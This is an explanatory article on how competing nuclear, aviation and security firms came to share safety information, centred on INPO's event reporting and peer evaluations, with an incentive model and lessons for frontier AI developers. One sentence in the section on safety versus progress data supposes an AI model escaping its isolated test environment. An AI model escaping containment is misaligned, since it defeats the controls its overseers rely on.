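# How competitors in nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals came to share safety information, and what carries over to frontier AI

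## Why competitors withhold safety information

Safety information sharing means competing firms telling one another about accidents, equipment faults and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). A firm that hears how a rival's pump failed can check its own pumps. Nuclear operators, airlines and drug companies once kept most of what they knew to themselves, but all now share safety information in some form, through reporting systems, pooled databases or public registers. Researchers and policymakers now ask whether frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, could do the same.

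In all three industries, competitors came to share safety information after a crisis. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open, as one had at an Ohio plant eighteen months before. In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 flew into a Virginia mountainside, six weeks after a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same high ground. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing the company of concealing trials in which its antidepressant paroxetine did little for children.

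In all three cases, someone already had the useful information, but it did not reach the people who needed it. Carelessness or dishonesty may explain some of this, but even a careful, honest firm can have good reason to keep quiet, because any harm from a report falls on the firm that makes it, while most of the benefit goes to others.

### What a firm risks and what it gains

A written account of a failure can be used as evidence against the company or employee that reports it. Lawyers trying to prove negligence routinely file freedom-of-information requests for aviation safety reports, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that works on air safety. By 2008 courts had forced the release of enough volunteered information that the foundation called for laws to protect it (*FSF Calls for Stronger Protection of Volunteered Aviation Safety Information*, 2008). A regulator may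 also treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing and fine the company or suspend the employee.

Companies may also withhold safety information because they fear bad publicity. Much of the economic work on this subject concerns computer security, because in 1998 the US government began to encourage competitors to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), industry bodies that collect and circulate reports of security breaches. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, cite IT executives who worried more about what breaches would do to consumer confidence than about the direct financial losses. They also describe how a report can help a rival. In January 2003 a security firm, Next Generation Software Services, broke off relations with CERT, the government-sponsored centre to which it had been reporting software flaws, claiming that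 CERT had passed its findings to third parties, including potential competitors.

The gains from sharing are slower and harder to measure. The firm may receive other firms' reports in return. Reporting a breach to a central agency may also earn it some trust by showing customers that it takes the problem seriously. Sharing also makes an accident at a rival less likely, which matters because the public and the regulator often hold a whole industry responsible for one firm's failure.

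Many firms have decided that sharing information is not worthwhile. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) cites a 2002 survey that asked whom companies notified after a security incident. About 48% of respondents said no one, and fewer than 10% named an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC).

How much a report helps a rival depends on whether it contains safety data or progress data. Safety data is information about hazards, failures and near misses that helps other firms avoid the same harm. Progress data is information about how far and how fast a firm's own development has advanced, which a rival could use to compete. For example, an AI developer's description of how a model escaped its isolated environment during testing is safety data, while the date the developer expects to finish training its next model is progress data. Some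 information is both, since a detailed account of the escape could also show a rival how capable the model is.

### A model of one firm's choice

A small model puts these considerations into one sum. It is this reference's own illustration, and its dollar figures are invented. In an industry of *n* firms, all the others already share their safety data, and one firm must decide whether to do the same. Its net gain from sharing, compared with silence, is:

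(*n* − 1)(*s* + *x*)*V* − (*n* − 1)*g* − *c*

- *V* is the amount by which one firm's report lowers another firm's expected accident loss (the cost of an accident multiplied by its probability).
- *s* is the share of a rival's loss that spills over to the firm.
- *x* is 1 if the pool cuts non-sharers off from everyone else's reports, and 0 if it lets them go on reading.
- *g* is the competitive harm the firm suffers for each rival it informs.
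- *c* is the cost of exposure: lawsuits, fines and bad press.

When the firm reports, each of its *n* − 1 rivals saves *V*. The firm gains *sV* from each rival's saving because it would have borne part of that rival's loss. The firm also reads *n* − 1 reports from the others, each worth *V*. These count as a gain from sharing only if the firm would have lost them by staying silent, which is why *x* multiplies *V* in the formula.

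Take ten firms, with *V* at $10m, *s* at 0.1, *c* at $30m and *g* at zero. If the pool admits everyone, sharing one report saves the nine rivals $90m in total but brings the firm only 9 × 0.1 × $10m = $9m and costs it $30m, a net loss of $21m. The firm therefore becomes a free rider, using others' reports and contributing none. Every firm faces the same incentive, so all ten withhold their reports, although each would be at least $60m better off if all of them shared (nine reports worth $90m, less the $30m).

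If the pool cuts off firms that do not contribute, sharing brings the firm 9 × 1.1 × $10m = $99m and leaves it with a net gain of $69m.

That second figure depends heavily on the assumption that the other nine already take part, because a firm loses nothing by being left out of an empty pool. Each existing member is worth $11m to a newcomer, so it takes three members, worth $33m, to cover the $30m cost of exposure. Four firms that joined together would therefore come out ahead, while a firm that joined alone would lose money. A crisis may be one of the few things that gets four rivals to join at once.

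### What economists have found

The older literature on information sharing between rivals concerns production costs and market demand, and its conclusions vary with the details. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (2023) cites a 1986 result by Esther Gal-Or that firms competing by choosing how much to produce will share information about their costs, because each benefits when its rivals estimate those costs accurately. Most such models assume that firms share truthfully. Gordon and colleagues cite an exception, a 1993 paper by Amir Ziv in which firms understate their costs so that competitors leave them more of the market. A safety pool has the same weakness, since a member can contribute trivial reports and withhold the important ones.

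Gordon and colleagues' own model more closely resembles the sharing of safety data. In it, two firms each spend money to lower the probability of a security breach. Each shares some fraction of what it learns, and that fraction of its spending also protects the other firm. If an outside body sets and enforces these fractions, both firms' expected costs fall. If the firms choose for themselves, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither firm would want to change alone) is for both to share nothing.

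An example with illustrative numbers shows why firms withhold information. Suppose each firm would spend $10m on security if neither shared, and each dollar of spending whose results its rival shares protects it as well as a dollar of its own. If both share the results of half their spending, each can spend $6.67m and be as secure as before, because it also benefits from half of the other's $6.67m. If one firm then stops sharing, its rival has to go back to spending $10m. The rival still shares the results of half of that, so the first firm can cut its own spending to $5m, saving $1.67m. The rival has the same incentive, so both stop sharing and go back to spending $10m.

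Free riding alone is enough to end the exchange in the model, which leaves out lawsuits and bad press and assumes that neither firm profits from a breach at the other. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) cites earlier models in which the cost of disclosure leads firms to share nothing unless there are audits or some secondary incentive. Gordon and colleagues also find that, even when sharing is enforced, a firm that receives good information may cut its own precautions so far that it ends up slightly less secure, although its total costs still fall.

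Gal-Or and Ghose are more hopeful because they consider how sharing affects customers. In their model, sharing makes both firms' products more attractive and softens price competition, so when one firm shares more, the other tends to follow. The benefit grows with the firms' size and the similarity of their products, which would make close competitors the best candidates for sharing. But the result requires a large effect on demand, and even then the firms share less than would be best for society. The model also fits a security software vendor better than a nuclear utility, whose customers seldom choose it for its reporting record. Both papers are theoretical, and Gordon and colleagues describe the evidence available to them as largely anecdotal.

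### Shared reputation

The spillover *s* represents shared reputation, which this literature treats as a common resource. Reputation is shared when one firm's accident damages public trust in all firms in the industry or brings regulation on them. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, explain that people who cannot tell careful firms from careless ones will judge, and sometimes punish, both. They quote the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US utilities set up after Three Mile Island: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

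Share prices partly support his view. Barnett and King cite earlier work in which a recall by one drug company lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals by 1%, and in which a recall at Ford or Chrysler cost General Motors more than it cost the company with the faulty cars. Their own study found that an average accident in the US chemical industry lowered the share price of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, and by about 1.1% afterwards. The effect became negligible after the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental commitments.

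A disaster can therefore raise an industry's spillover several times over. The percentages are falls in rivals' market value, not direct measures of *s*. The statistical models also explain only 1% to 2% of the movement in share prices, and Barnett and King do not claim that these losses drove the firms to organise. The value of *s* can also be negative, because passengers who avoid one airline after a crash may book with another. A firm that profits from a rival's trouble has another reason not to share its warnings.

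Responsible Care also had a free-rider problem. An accident at a member firm did less damage to other firms, but members were no better protected from this spillover than nonmembers, so a company could benefit without joining.

### Making sharing pay

The formula implies four ways to change a firm's decision. One is to lower *c*, the cost of exposure, for instance by removing names from reports or promising not to punish people who come forward. In the ten-firm example with an open pool, *c* would have to fall from $30m to below $9m. Another is to limit *g*, the harm to the firm from informing each rival, by confining the exchange to safety data. This matters more in a large industry, because the firm suffers that harm once for every rival it informs.

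Raising *s* is harder to do on purpose. In the example it would have to exceed one third. Gordon and colleagues propose a scheme that in effect raises it to 1. The sharing body charges each member for the losses that other members actually suffer and pays back a fixed subsidy. Each firm then cares about the others' losses as much as its own, and the firm in the example would gain $60m by sharing, even in an open pool. The body would need to verify every loss and know every member's risks, which few industries would allow.

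Cutting off free riders makes the largest difference, worth $90m to the firm in the example, but it also costs each member $9m. Without the nine members' reports, the excluded firm's expected accident losses rise by $90m, and a tenth of that spills over to each member. The more an industry depends on a shared reputation, the less believable the threat of exclusion becomes. The excluded firm's passengers or patients would probably object to it too.

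A government can also penalize firms that conceal events. In the open pool, the expected penalty would have to exceed $21m for firms to gain by disclosing, so if the regulator discovers only one concealed event in four, the fine itself must exceed $84m. Concealment is hard to detect because, as Laube and Böhme (2016) note, an auditor cannot tell a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. In their model of laws that oblige firms to report security breaches to an authority, it may be difficult to set a penalty at which the law does more good than harm.

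Breach notification laws have had mixed results. *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws* concludes that companies comply when authorities enforce sanctions, and that fear for their reputation is a major reason why companies disobey. Fewer than 0.05% of American companies reported a breach over the eight years it examined, though incomplete records and unnoticed breaches may partly explain the low figure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they judge it material. According to HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, critics of such deadlines object that a firm may have to reveal a weakness before it can repair it, which gives the firm a motive to manipulate what it reports.

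In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think some compulsion is unavoidable for AI, because they doubt that any voluntary system will persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and insurers would profit from the data. But they criticize insurers almost as strongly, for holding back claims data for a pricing advantage and sometimes helping clients hide damaging information. They also count aviation's voluntary reporting schemes among the successes, so their pessimism is specific to AI developers.

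## How an event at one nuclear plant reaches the others

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the water cooling the reactor. It should have closed once the pressure came down, but it didn't, and water kept escaping. The pressure fell while the water level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators, apparently trusting the level, interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. They were lucky that the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes they stopped the leak by closing a backup valve.

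The same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and this time the leak went on for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They also misread the rising water level and cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the core without water. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter set up to investigate the accident, concluded in its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* that the core would have escaped damage despite the stuck valve if the operators had left the pumps alone.

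Several people had seen the danger. Both reactors came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), and one of its engineers had written in an internal memo that if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior B&W engineer warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but the Kemeny Commission found that his warning "fell between the cracks". An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, independently analyzed the problem and sent his findings to both B&W and the NRC. None of these warnings reached the companies running the plants. Relief valves had stuck open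 at B&W plants nine times before the accident, and B&W had not told its customers about those failures either.

B&W had reactors to sell, which may have given it a reason to keep quiet. The NRC had no such reason and already had a programme for notifying plant owners, but it sent no notice about this. The Kemeny Commission described a serious lack of communication within and among the companies that built and ran the plant, and a similar problem inside the NRC. Removing the penalties for disclosure would not have been enough. Someone also had to be responsible for reading each plant's reports and deciding which ones the other plants needed to see.

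### An institute owned by the utilities

The commission recommended a systematic way of gathering and analysing operating experience (the industry's term for lessons from events at working plants) and an international network to share those lessons quickly. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident, according to Fertel's *Statement for the Record* to the US Senate (2009). Fertel headed the Nuclear Energy Institute, which sets the industry's common policy positions.

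INPO is a non-profit company in Atlanta. Its members fund it through dues and elect its board, which is mostly made up of utility chief executives. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it from the start. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) in effect attributes this commitment to their shared reputation. INPO is a trusted intermediary, a body that receives reports and passes on the lessons but is neither a competitor nor an enforcer. Because utilities own it, its independence depends largely on their willingness to let it criticize them.

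INPO's programme for handling events was the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN). The Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, another industry body, began developing it shortly after the accident. INPO joined the work in early 1980 and was managing the programme by the start of 1982.

### One event, step by step

INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982) describes the procedure in enough detail to show how it would have applied to the Davis-Besse event if the relief valve had stuck open in 1982 instead of 1977.

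The plant would first have posted a short notice on Nuclear Notepad, a computer network linking INPO and the utilities. INPO asked its members to post any important event promptly, partly to stop rumours. If INPO learned of an event that the plant had not posted, it asked the plant for an entry. If the utility declined, INPO asked permission to post a preliminary notice itself.

A fuller account would have followed in a licensee event report, which federal rules require plants to file with the NRC. About a fifth of these reports concerned events that plants had to tell the NRC about within 24 hours, and the rest were due within 30 days. Utilities mailed INPO a copy at the same time, so INPO did not have to wait for the NRC to process the report and put it in its public document room. If the report lacked detail, INPO telephoned a technical contact each utility had named for this purpose.

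An experienced engineer at INPO then screened the report against a one-page list of criteria, two of which closely fit Davis-Besse. An event counted as significant if it could have been a greater threat under different plant conditions, and the valve had stuck when the plant was at only 9% power. An event also counted if operators had made an error because they fundamentally misunderstood how the plant behaves, as the crew did when they interfered with the pumps. A third criterion covered recurring events, so the other stuck valves might have counted even if each one had looked minor.

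If the reviewer judged a report insignificant, a second reviewer read it independently, and INPO closed the file only if both agreed. Doubtful cases went back for more analysis. The list also had a category for significant events that someone else, such as the manufacturer or the NRC, had already dealt with adequately, so that INPO did not repeat their work. This category carried some risk. B&W and the NRC had both investigated the 1977 event, and a reviewer who assumed they had also warned the other plants would have ended the review.

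Once INPO had classed the event as significant, it would have sent every member a Significant Event Report over the network as an early alert. Its engineers would then have worked with the plant, and if necessary the manufacturer, to work out the causes and possible remedies. For a major event, INPO could send a team to the plant for two to five days to interview staff and collect data.

If other plants needed to act, INPO normally issued a Significant Operating Experience Report, a concise document that described the event, explained why it mattered and made recommendations. INPO coloured each report red, yellow or green for immediate, prompt or normal attention. The colours helped plants follow the NRC's rules after Three Mile Island, which required them to keep unimportant information from obscuring urgent warnings.

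Each utility then had to decide whether the recommendations applied to its own reactors and what to change. INPO described what a remedy should achieve and left the specific measures to the plant, since it could not write a separate report for every design. During later regular evaluations of the plant, INPO's teams checked what the utility had done about each report. By 2007 INPO expected its members to respond to everything its events analysis identified as needing improvement, and it backed this expectation with plant ratings and the threat of suspension.

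Utilities filed about 4,900 licensee event reports in 1981, up from 900 in 1973, mainly because there were more plants and stricter reporting rules. INPO estimated that 3% to 4% of events received detailed analysis, which would be 150 to 200 events at 5,000 reports a year. That is few enough for each utility to study properly, and not all of them led to recommendations.

### The public record beside it

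SEE-IN could work in large part because plants already had to report events to the NRC. Once a utility had filed an event report, the regulator had it and the public could read it, so sending INPO a copy added little risk. Utilities could still choose whether to provide early notice and extra detail, which came from internal plant reports, and it helped that INPO kept its own reports confidential.

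In *Use of INPO See-in Program (Generic Letter No. 82-04)* (1982), which went to every licensed plant, the NRC noted that screening several thousand reports a year would be expensive for any one utility and endorsed INPO's programme as a way to do it once for everybody. It still held each utility responsible for acting on the results. The government therefore required plants to learn from one another's events, while the industry did much of the work.

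The NRC also sends out its own warnings. *Nuclear (Information) Power* (Lochbaum, 2016) counts thousands of them since Three Mile Island. It is a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the industry. The NRC's bulletins and generic letters typically require owners to show that their plants are not vulnerable or to fix the problem. One in 2003 warned of debris that could block the emergency cooling pumps after a pipe break. Information notices only describe what happened elsewhere, such as when a stray bullet from a plant's firing range hit a worker in the leg.

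Inspectors from the regulator, the NRC, still review every licensee event report, under *Follow-up of Events and Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2025), a procedure in force since September 2025. Under another procedure, they compare a plant's current problems with the lessons it has received from elsewhere, to see whether similar problems keep happening.

Outsiders can judge the NRC's warnings but not INPO's. Lochbaum could not cite a single INPO event report because the institute guarded them so closely. He nevertheless credited INPO, unlike the NRC, with collecting solutions and good practices as well as failures. INPO's database of equipment failures has also been useful outside the industry. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used its entries from 1998 to 2007 to study emergency diesel generators, and found that when one failed to start, the controls were usually the reason,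 which a single plant has too few generators to establish.

### Davis-Besse again

In 2002 Davis-Besse had another serious event. Pressurized water reactors like this one have boric acid in their cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, and the acid corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks. At Davis-Besse it had eaten into the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

According to INPO, leaks from such systems had already caused a number of notable events since the early 1980s, and in some cases had corroded parts that hold in the reactor's pressure. Both INPO and the NRC had increased their oversight as a result. In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, had also formed a group to write guidance on deteriorating reactor materials.

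The 1977 warning had never reached the operators who needed it. By 2002 the industry had long known about the hazard and had a system for spreading warnings, but the plant still let the damage develop, and INPO's periodic evaluations did not prevent it. INPO blamed the plant's safety culture, by which it means the values and behaviour that make nuclear safety the overriding priority. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the organisation that was supposed to notice the problem.

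INPO responded with another Significant Operating Experience Report, in which it asked every plant to discuss the case with all its nuclear managers and supervisors, to assess its own respect for nuclear safety periodically, and to resolve any abnormal condition that staff could not readily explain. By 2007 every US plant had carried out the recommendations, according to INPO, whose teams had checked each one. In 2003 INPO also began visiting plants to examine how they controlled boric acid corrosion. These visits tested plants more directly than discussions of culture did, because inspectors could look at the leaks.

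The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) found the same weakness when it reviewed events at US plants in 2010. It concluded that problems staff had recognized but misdiagnosed or left unresolved often caused significant events or made them worse. Lochbaum observed that very few event reports describe something new, and that the hard part is making a repair last into the next decade without undoing an earlier one. Both criticisms come from the same organisation, but INPO's figures also show old problems returning. Main generator failures that disrupted plants doubled between 1999 and 2003, more than twenty years after the industry began pooling its experience.

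Over the longer period the record is much better. According to INPO, a typical US plant had six automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and by 2007 most had none. In 2009 Fertel quoted the NRC as reporting that significant reactor events had fallen to nearly zero over twenty years. But other large changes also followed Three Mile Island. Before the accident the country had only four control-room simulators for training operators, and later every plant had its own. The NRC also expanded its corps of resident inspectors. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from sharing.

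### Chernobyl and the network abroad

INPO was already screening events from foreign plants in 1982. The Chernobyl explosion in 1986 gave operators elsewhere a stronger reason to organise, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) was then formed, about ten years after INPO. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive vice president described WANO's purpose as sharing best practices and lessons. He said INPO helps foreign operators largely because poor performance anywhere could harm the plants in INPO's own region.

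WANO works through regional centres. INPO hosts the one in Atlanta, whose members include plants in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The two bodies exchange reports and inspectors. WANO republished INPO's report on the Davis-Besse corrosion for its own members, and about every six years a WANO review of each US plant replaces an INPO evaluation.

The network has kept running through Russia's war in Ukraine, although both countries have large nuclear industries. Several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war, Place told Gallier, and INPO lent staff to help Paris with the extra plants. WANO is also setting up a centre in Shanghai.

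### The system in 2026

INPO still writes reports on single events and on trends across plants, with recommendations for stations. It now has about 300 staff, plus about 60 on loan from the industry. Since about 2023, every plant in its region, including those abroad, has reported the same data. Its strategy for the 2020s is to halve the number of consequential events, which it regards as precursors of more serious ones. Place said that the industry had beaten its target every year, although INPO defines and counts these events itself.

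Artificial intelligence now does some of the sorting. When a utility reports an equipment failure or a human error, software assigns tags based on keywords so that INPO can track trends. Utilities use similar tools on their own problem reports to find patterns that staff searching by hand might miss. INPO is also working with the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute on a language model that would draw on more than 40 years of INPO data, the other two bodies' research and the NRC's public documents. INPO plans to offer the model to the whole US industry first and then to the other plants in its region.

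Better searching would have helped somebody looking for stuck relief valves in 1978. But it also creates a new way to miss a warning, because an event with the wrong tag is left out of the trend it belongs to. The second reviewer in the 1982 procedure guarded against a similar mistake. A search tool would also have done little for Davis-Besse in 2002, because the industry already knew about the hazard.

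Sharing information is harder for new reactor companies, which compete for customers and investors with their own designs. Utilities have mostly not competed over reactor designs, and INPO's rules forbid them to use its information for commercial advantage. Place told Gallier that the new companies understandably want to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO was drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some of them just to have conversations. In terms of the earlier model, these companies have more to lose from each rival they inform. Safety data is also harder to separate from progress data when a reactor is still under development, because an account of a construction fault may reveal how far along the project is.

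Some have decided to join anyway. In July 2026 INPO admitted its first advanced reactor company, TerraPower, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Others take part only through INPO's supplier programme, and in January Place said that INPO had had little contact with still others, many of them developers of very small reactors. Some companies are seeking authorization for pilot reactors from the Department of Energy instead of the NRC, and INPO had not yet decided what role it would have at those sites.

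## Peer ratings, insurance and the nuclear regulator

INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant, but a chief executive who ignored its findings would lose standing among other chief executives and probably pay more for insurance. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down. Much of this pressure begins with INPO's plant evaluation, which takes place about every two years.

### Two weeks at a plant

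According to INPO's 2007 description of its evaluations, a team of 15 to 20 people visits the plant. The team includes licensed reactor operators and other specialists on loan from rival utilities, some of the host's own staff and an experienced industry executive as adviser. The visitors also learn how another plant solves problems they have at home. Utilities lent more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, gives an expected figure of about 650 for 2025.

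The team studies the plant's data before visiting. On site, it watches people work and tests control-room crews on a simulator. It compares what it sees with INPO's written objectives, which the industry helps draft and which often go beyond the law. NRC inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal standards, whereas INPO's team assesses how far it falls short of the best plants. The team also considers matters that are harder to inspect, such as whether managers look for their own mistakes.

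Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, described one visit to members at Nine Mile Point, a plant in New York. Twenty evaluators spent two weeks following jobs by every group on the site. At the exit meeting they named five strengths and two areas for improvement, and the final report was due about a month later.

The utility's chief executive attends the exit meeting and may also hear impressions too subjective for the written report. The utility then commits to specific remedies, and the next team checks whether they worked.

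The chief executive also receives a grade. INPO first prepared an overall assessment of each plant for a meeting of chief executives in 1983, and its board then agreed to give every chief executive one in private after each evaluation. It later became a number from 1 to 5. INPO's definitions from October 1987 are among the papers attached to Austin (1988), a letter to the NRC from the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company:

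| Rating | Overall performance | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | None significant |
| 2 | Exemplary | None significant |
| 3 | Meets the high standards nuclear power requires | Possibly a few significant ones |
| 4 | Generally meets those standards | Significant ones in several areas |
| 5 | Below the industry's standard of acceptable performance | Measurably smaller margin of safety, needing immediate action |

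By 2007 INPO had not given a 5 in more than a decade, and Bradshaw described the scale as running from 1 to 4. His plant had a 2, and its staff were hoping for a 1.

INPO treats the details of each evaluation as private between itself and the utility, but chief executives find out how they compare. In 1987 the grade came with a chart of the ratings of all operating plants, and INPO strongly urged each chief executive to show the chart to his board. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives one another's ratings, by name. The executives had good reason to care about one another's low ratings, since an accident at any plant would damage them all.

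Since 2014 INPO staff have monitored plants' data between its periodic visits, with one person following about six plants, and INPO gives more attention to plants it considers a risk to the industry. In January 2026 just under 70% of plants were in the category that receives the least attention, an INPO executive told Gallier, and INPO wanted 90% there by 2030. This approach spares good plants some disruption but makes INPO more dependent on data that the plants themselves report.

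### The insurer and the regulator

US nuclear utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. When one plant has a large loss, the other members help pay for it. This resembles a weak version of the scheme Gordon and colleagues proposed, in which each firm bears part of the others' losses.

NEIL therefore reads INPO's reports to find out which plants are badly run. In 1984 it made access to the reports a condition of insuring Philadelphia Electric, which told INPO to send NEIL every evaluation of its plants. INPO's chapter in the 2026 report confirms that evaluation results affect members' insurance rates. It does not give the size of the effect, so outsiders cannot tell whether the premium is a serious cost or mainly another mark of disapproval.

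If a member does not respond to criticism, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the member's chief executive and then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the member. INPO said in 2007 that it had never needed to do this, but that suspension would limit a utility's ability to obtain insurance. Since the NRC requires operators to insure against damage to their own sites, a suspended utility might be unable to keep its reactors running.

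This makes the threat of exclusion more believable than in the ten-firm example, where cutting off a firm left it more dangerous and the other firms bore part of the added risk. A plant that closes for lack of insurance does not expose the others to the same risk of an accident.

The NRC also adds to INPO's influence in less drastic ways. It accepts INPO's accreditation of training programmes as a way of meeting a federal rule on training. A separate board, on which utility staff hold at most two of the five seats, can put a plant's programmes on probation or withdraw their accreditation. If a utility has not reported a violation that the law requires it to report, INPO must make sure the NRC hears of it. But INPO does not enforce the NRC's rules, and whether the NRC sees a plant's evaluation generally depends on the utility.

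### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania, tested all of these pressures. Much of the story comes from a confidential letter that Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to the company's board in January 1988. The letter became public after a freedom-of-information request.

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that the plant was getting worse. They told the company's top two executives that managers were unwilling to correct poor work. INPO brought its next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5. TMIA, a campaign group, reports that the team recorded 431 shortfalls. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low", but found the managers defensive.

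In March 1986 the plant's operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar events had already happened elsewhere, but Peach Bottom had not trained its operators on them. Pate met Everett in private to complain. In June the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, and that autumn the NRC's chairman also met Everett.

INPO returned in October 1986, saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4. But operators had been sleeping on the night shift for at least five months before the plant closed the following March, according to *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* in the Los Angeles Times, so the practice had begun by about the time of INPO's visit.

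The NRC learned of the sleeping from contractors, not from INPO. Late in 1986 the company had assigned six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers, and when that achieved nothing they told the NRC.

The regulator received the report on 24 March 1987, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). A week later it ordered the company to shut down, within 36 hours, the one reactor still running. Its investigators had confirmed that operators slept on duty and sometimes left the control room unattended, Stello (1988) told the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*.

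In its first recovery plan, Philadelphia Electric mostly blamed the operators. INPO told a board committee in August that the company's approach to running its reactors had not changed. It evaluated the closed plant in September and gave it another rating of 5.

That evaluation also showed how little use Peach Bottom had made of warnings from other plants. INPO reopened 25 recommendations from its Significant Operating Experience Reports that the plant had marked as complete, because the plant's actions had not solved the problems. More than 140 of INPO's early alerts from before 1986 were still waiting for review or action. Between February 1985 and April 1987 the plant had nine events related to warnings it had already received. INPO had passed on the information, but its previous evaluations had not made the plant use it.

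At the exit meeting, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized. In December the company at first refused to show INPO the interviews from its internal investigation. After it relented, INPO's reviewer found reports in them of rubber-band fights, video games and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Pate sent his letter to the board's committee on 11 January 1988. He called the conduct at the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and held headquarters responsible. The company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs, he wrote, but apparently nobody at headquarters had faced any consequences, and moving the same executives into new posts would not help. He wanted every director to have a copy and asked the company to send others to NEIL, the NRC and the utilities that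 owned shares in the plant.

John Austin, the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". He and Everett left their posts in the following months.

The order of events suggests that Pate's letter contributed to their departure, but the board might have replaced them anyway. The plant had been closed for nine months by then, and the NRC had publicly rejected the company's attempt to blame the operators. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. The closure cost the company about $250m, including its share of a record $1.25m fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

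INPO had identified the main problem, weak management, 27 months before the shutdown. Its private criticism and lowest rating did not persuade Everett to fix it, and neither did a fine from the NRC. The directors listened to INPO once the NRC had closed the plant.

### Rees's argument

Rees took his title from a remark by INPO's founding chairman that each licensee is a hostage of the others. He argued that after Three Mile Island the utilities became a community that regulated itself. They agreed on standards through INPO, sent their own people to inspect one another, and made chief executives answer to their peers. In his account, this changed how utilities ran their plants in ways that government rules alone could not, although fear of the NRC gave INPO much of its authority.

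Rees relied largely on INPO's own documents and interviews with people in the industry. These are good evidence of how the pressure worked and why managers felt it. They are weaker evidence of how much safer the plants became, partly because the people he interviewed had an interest in INPO's success, and partly because every operator had joined, which left no American plants outside INPO for comparison.

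Peach Bottom supports only part of his argument. The other utilities did send executives to advise the company, and INPO did confront its board, but for more than two years Everett did not act as if he feared his peers' judgement. Peer pressure could also have superficial effects. In 1987 INPO's visitors criticized Philadelphia Electric because a manager wanted fewer temporary modifications at Limerick, its other nuclear plant, on the grounds that INPO disliked them rather than that they posed a risk.

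In the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, made a case similar to Rees's. He credited INPO with making plants safer and more profitable. But he wrote that industries regulate themselves more from fear of disaster and harsher government rules than from altruism. Peach Bottom fits that description better than it fits the idea of a community of conscientious peers.

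### Who should see the ratings

Critics object that secrecy protects bad operators. In January 1986 INPO told Everett that it had put Peach Bottom in its lowest category, but people living near the plant had no way of knowing. INPO asked utilities not to give evaluation reports to outsiders, numbered the copies of its preliminary findings, and planned to destroy its field notes within 30 days of the final report. Campaigners later sued to obtain some of INPO's other reports.

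INPO replies that its evaluations depend on plant staff talking openly, which they will do only if they trust INPO to use what they say privately and constructively. It argues that if outsiders misused its reports, utilities would tell it less and its own teams would write less candidly. When reporters asked about Peach Bottom in 1987, a spokeswoman said INPO preferred to deal with troubled plants directly.

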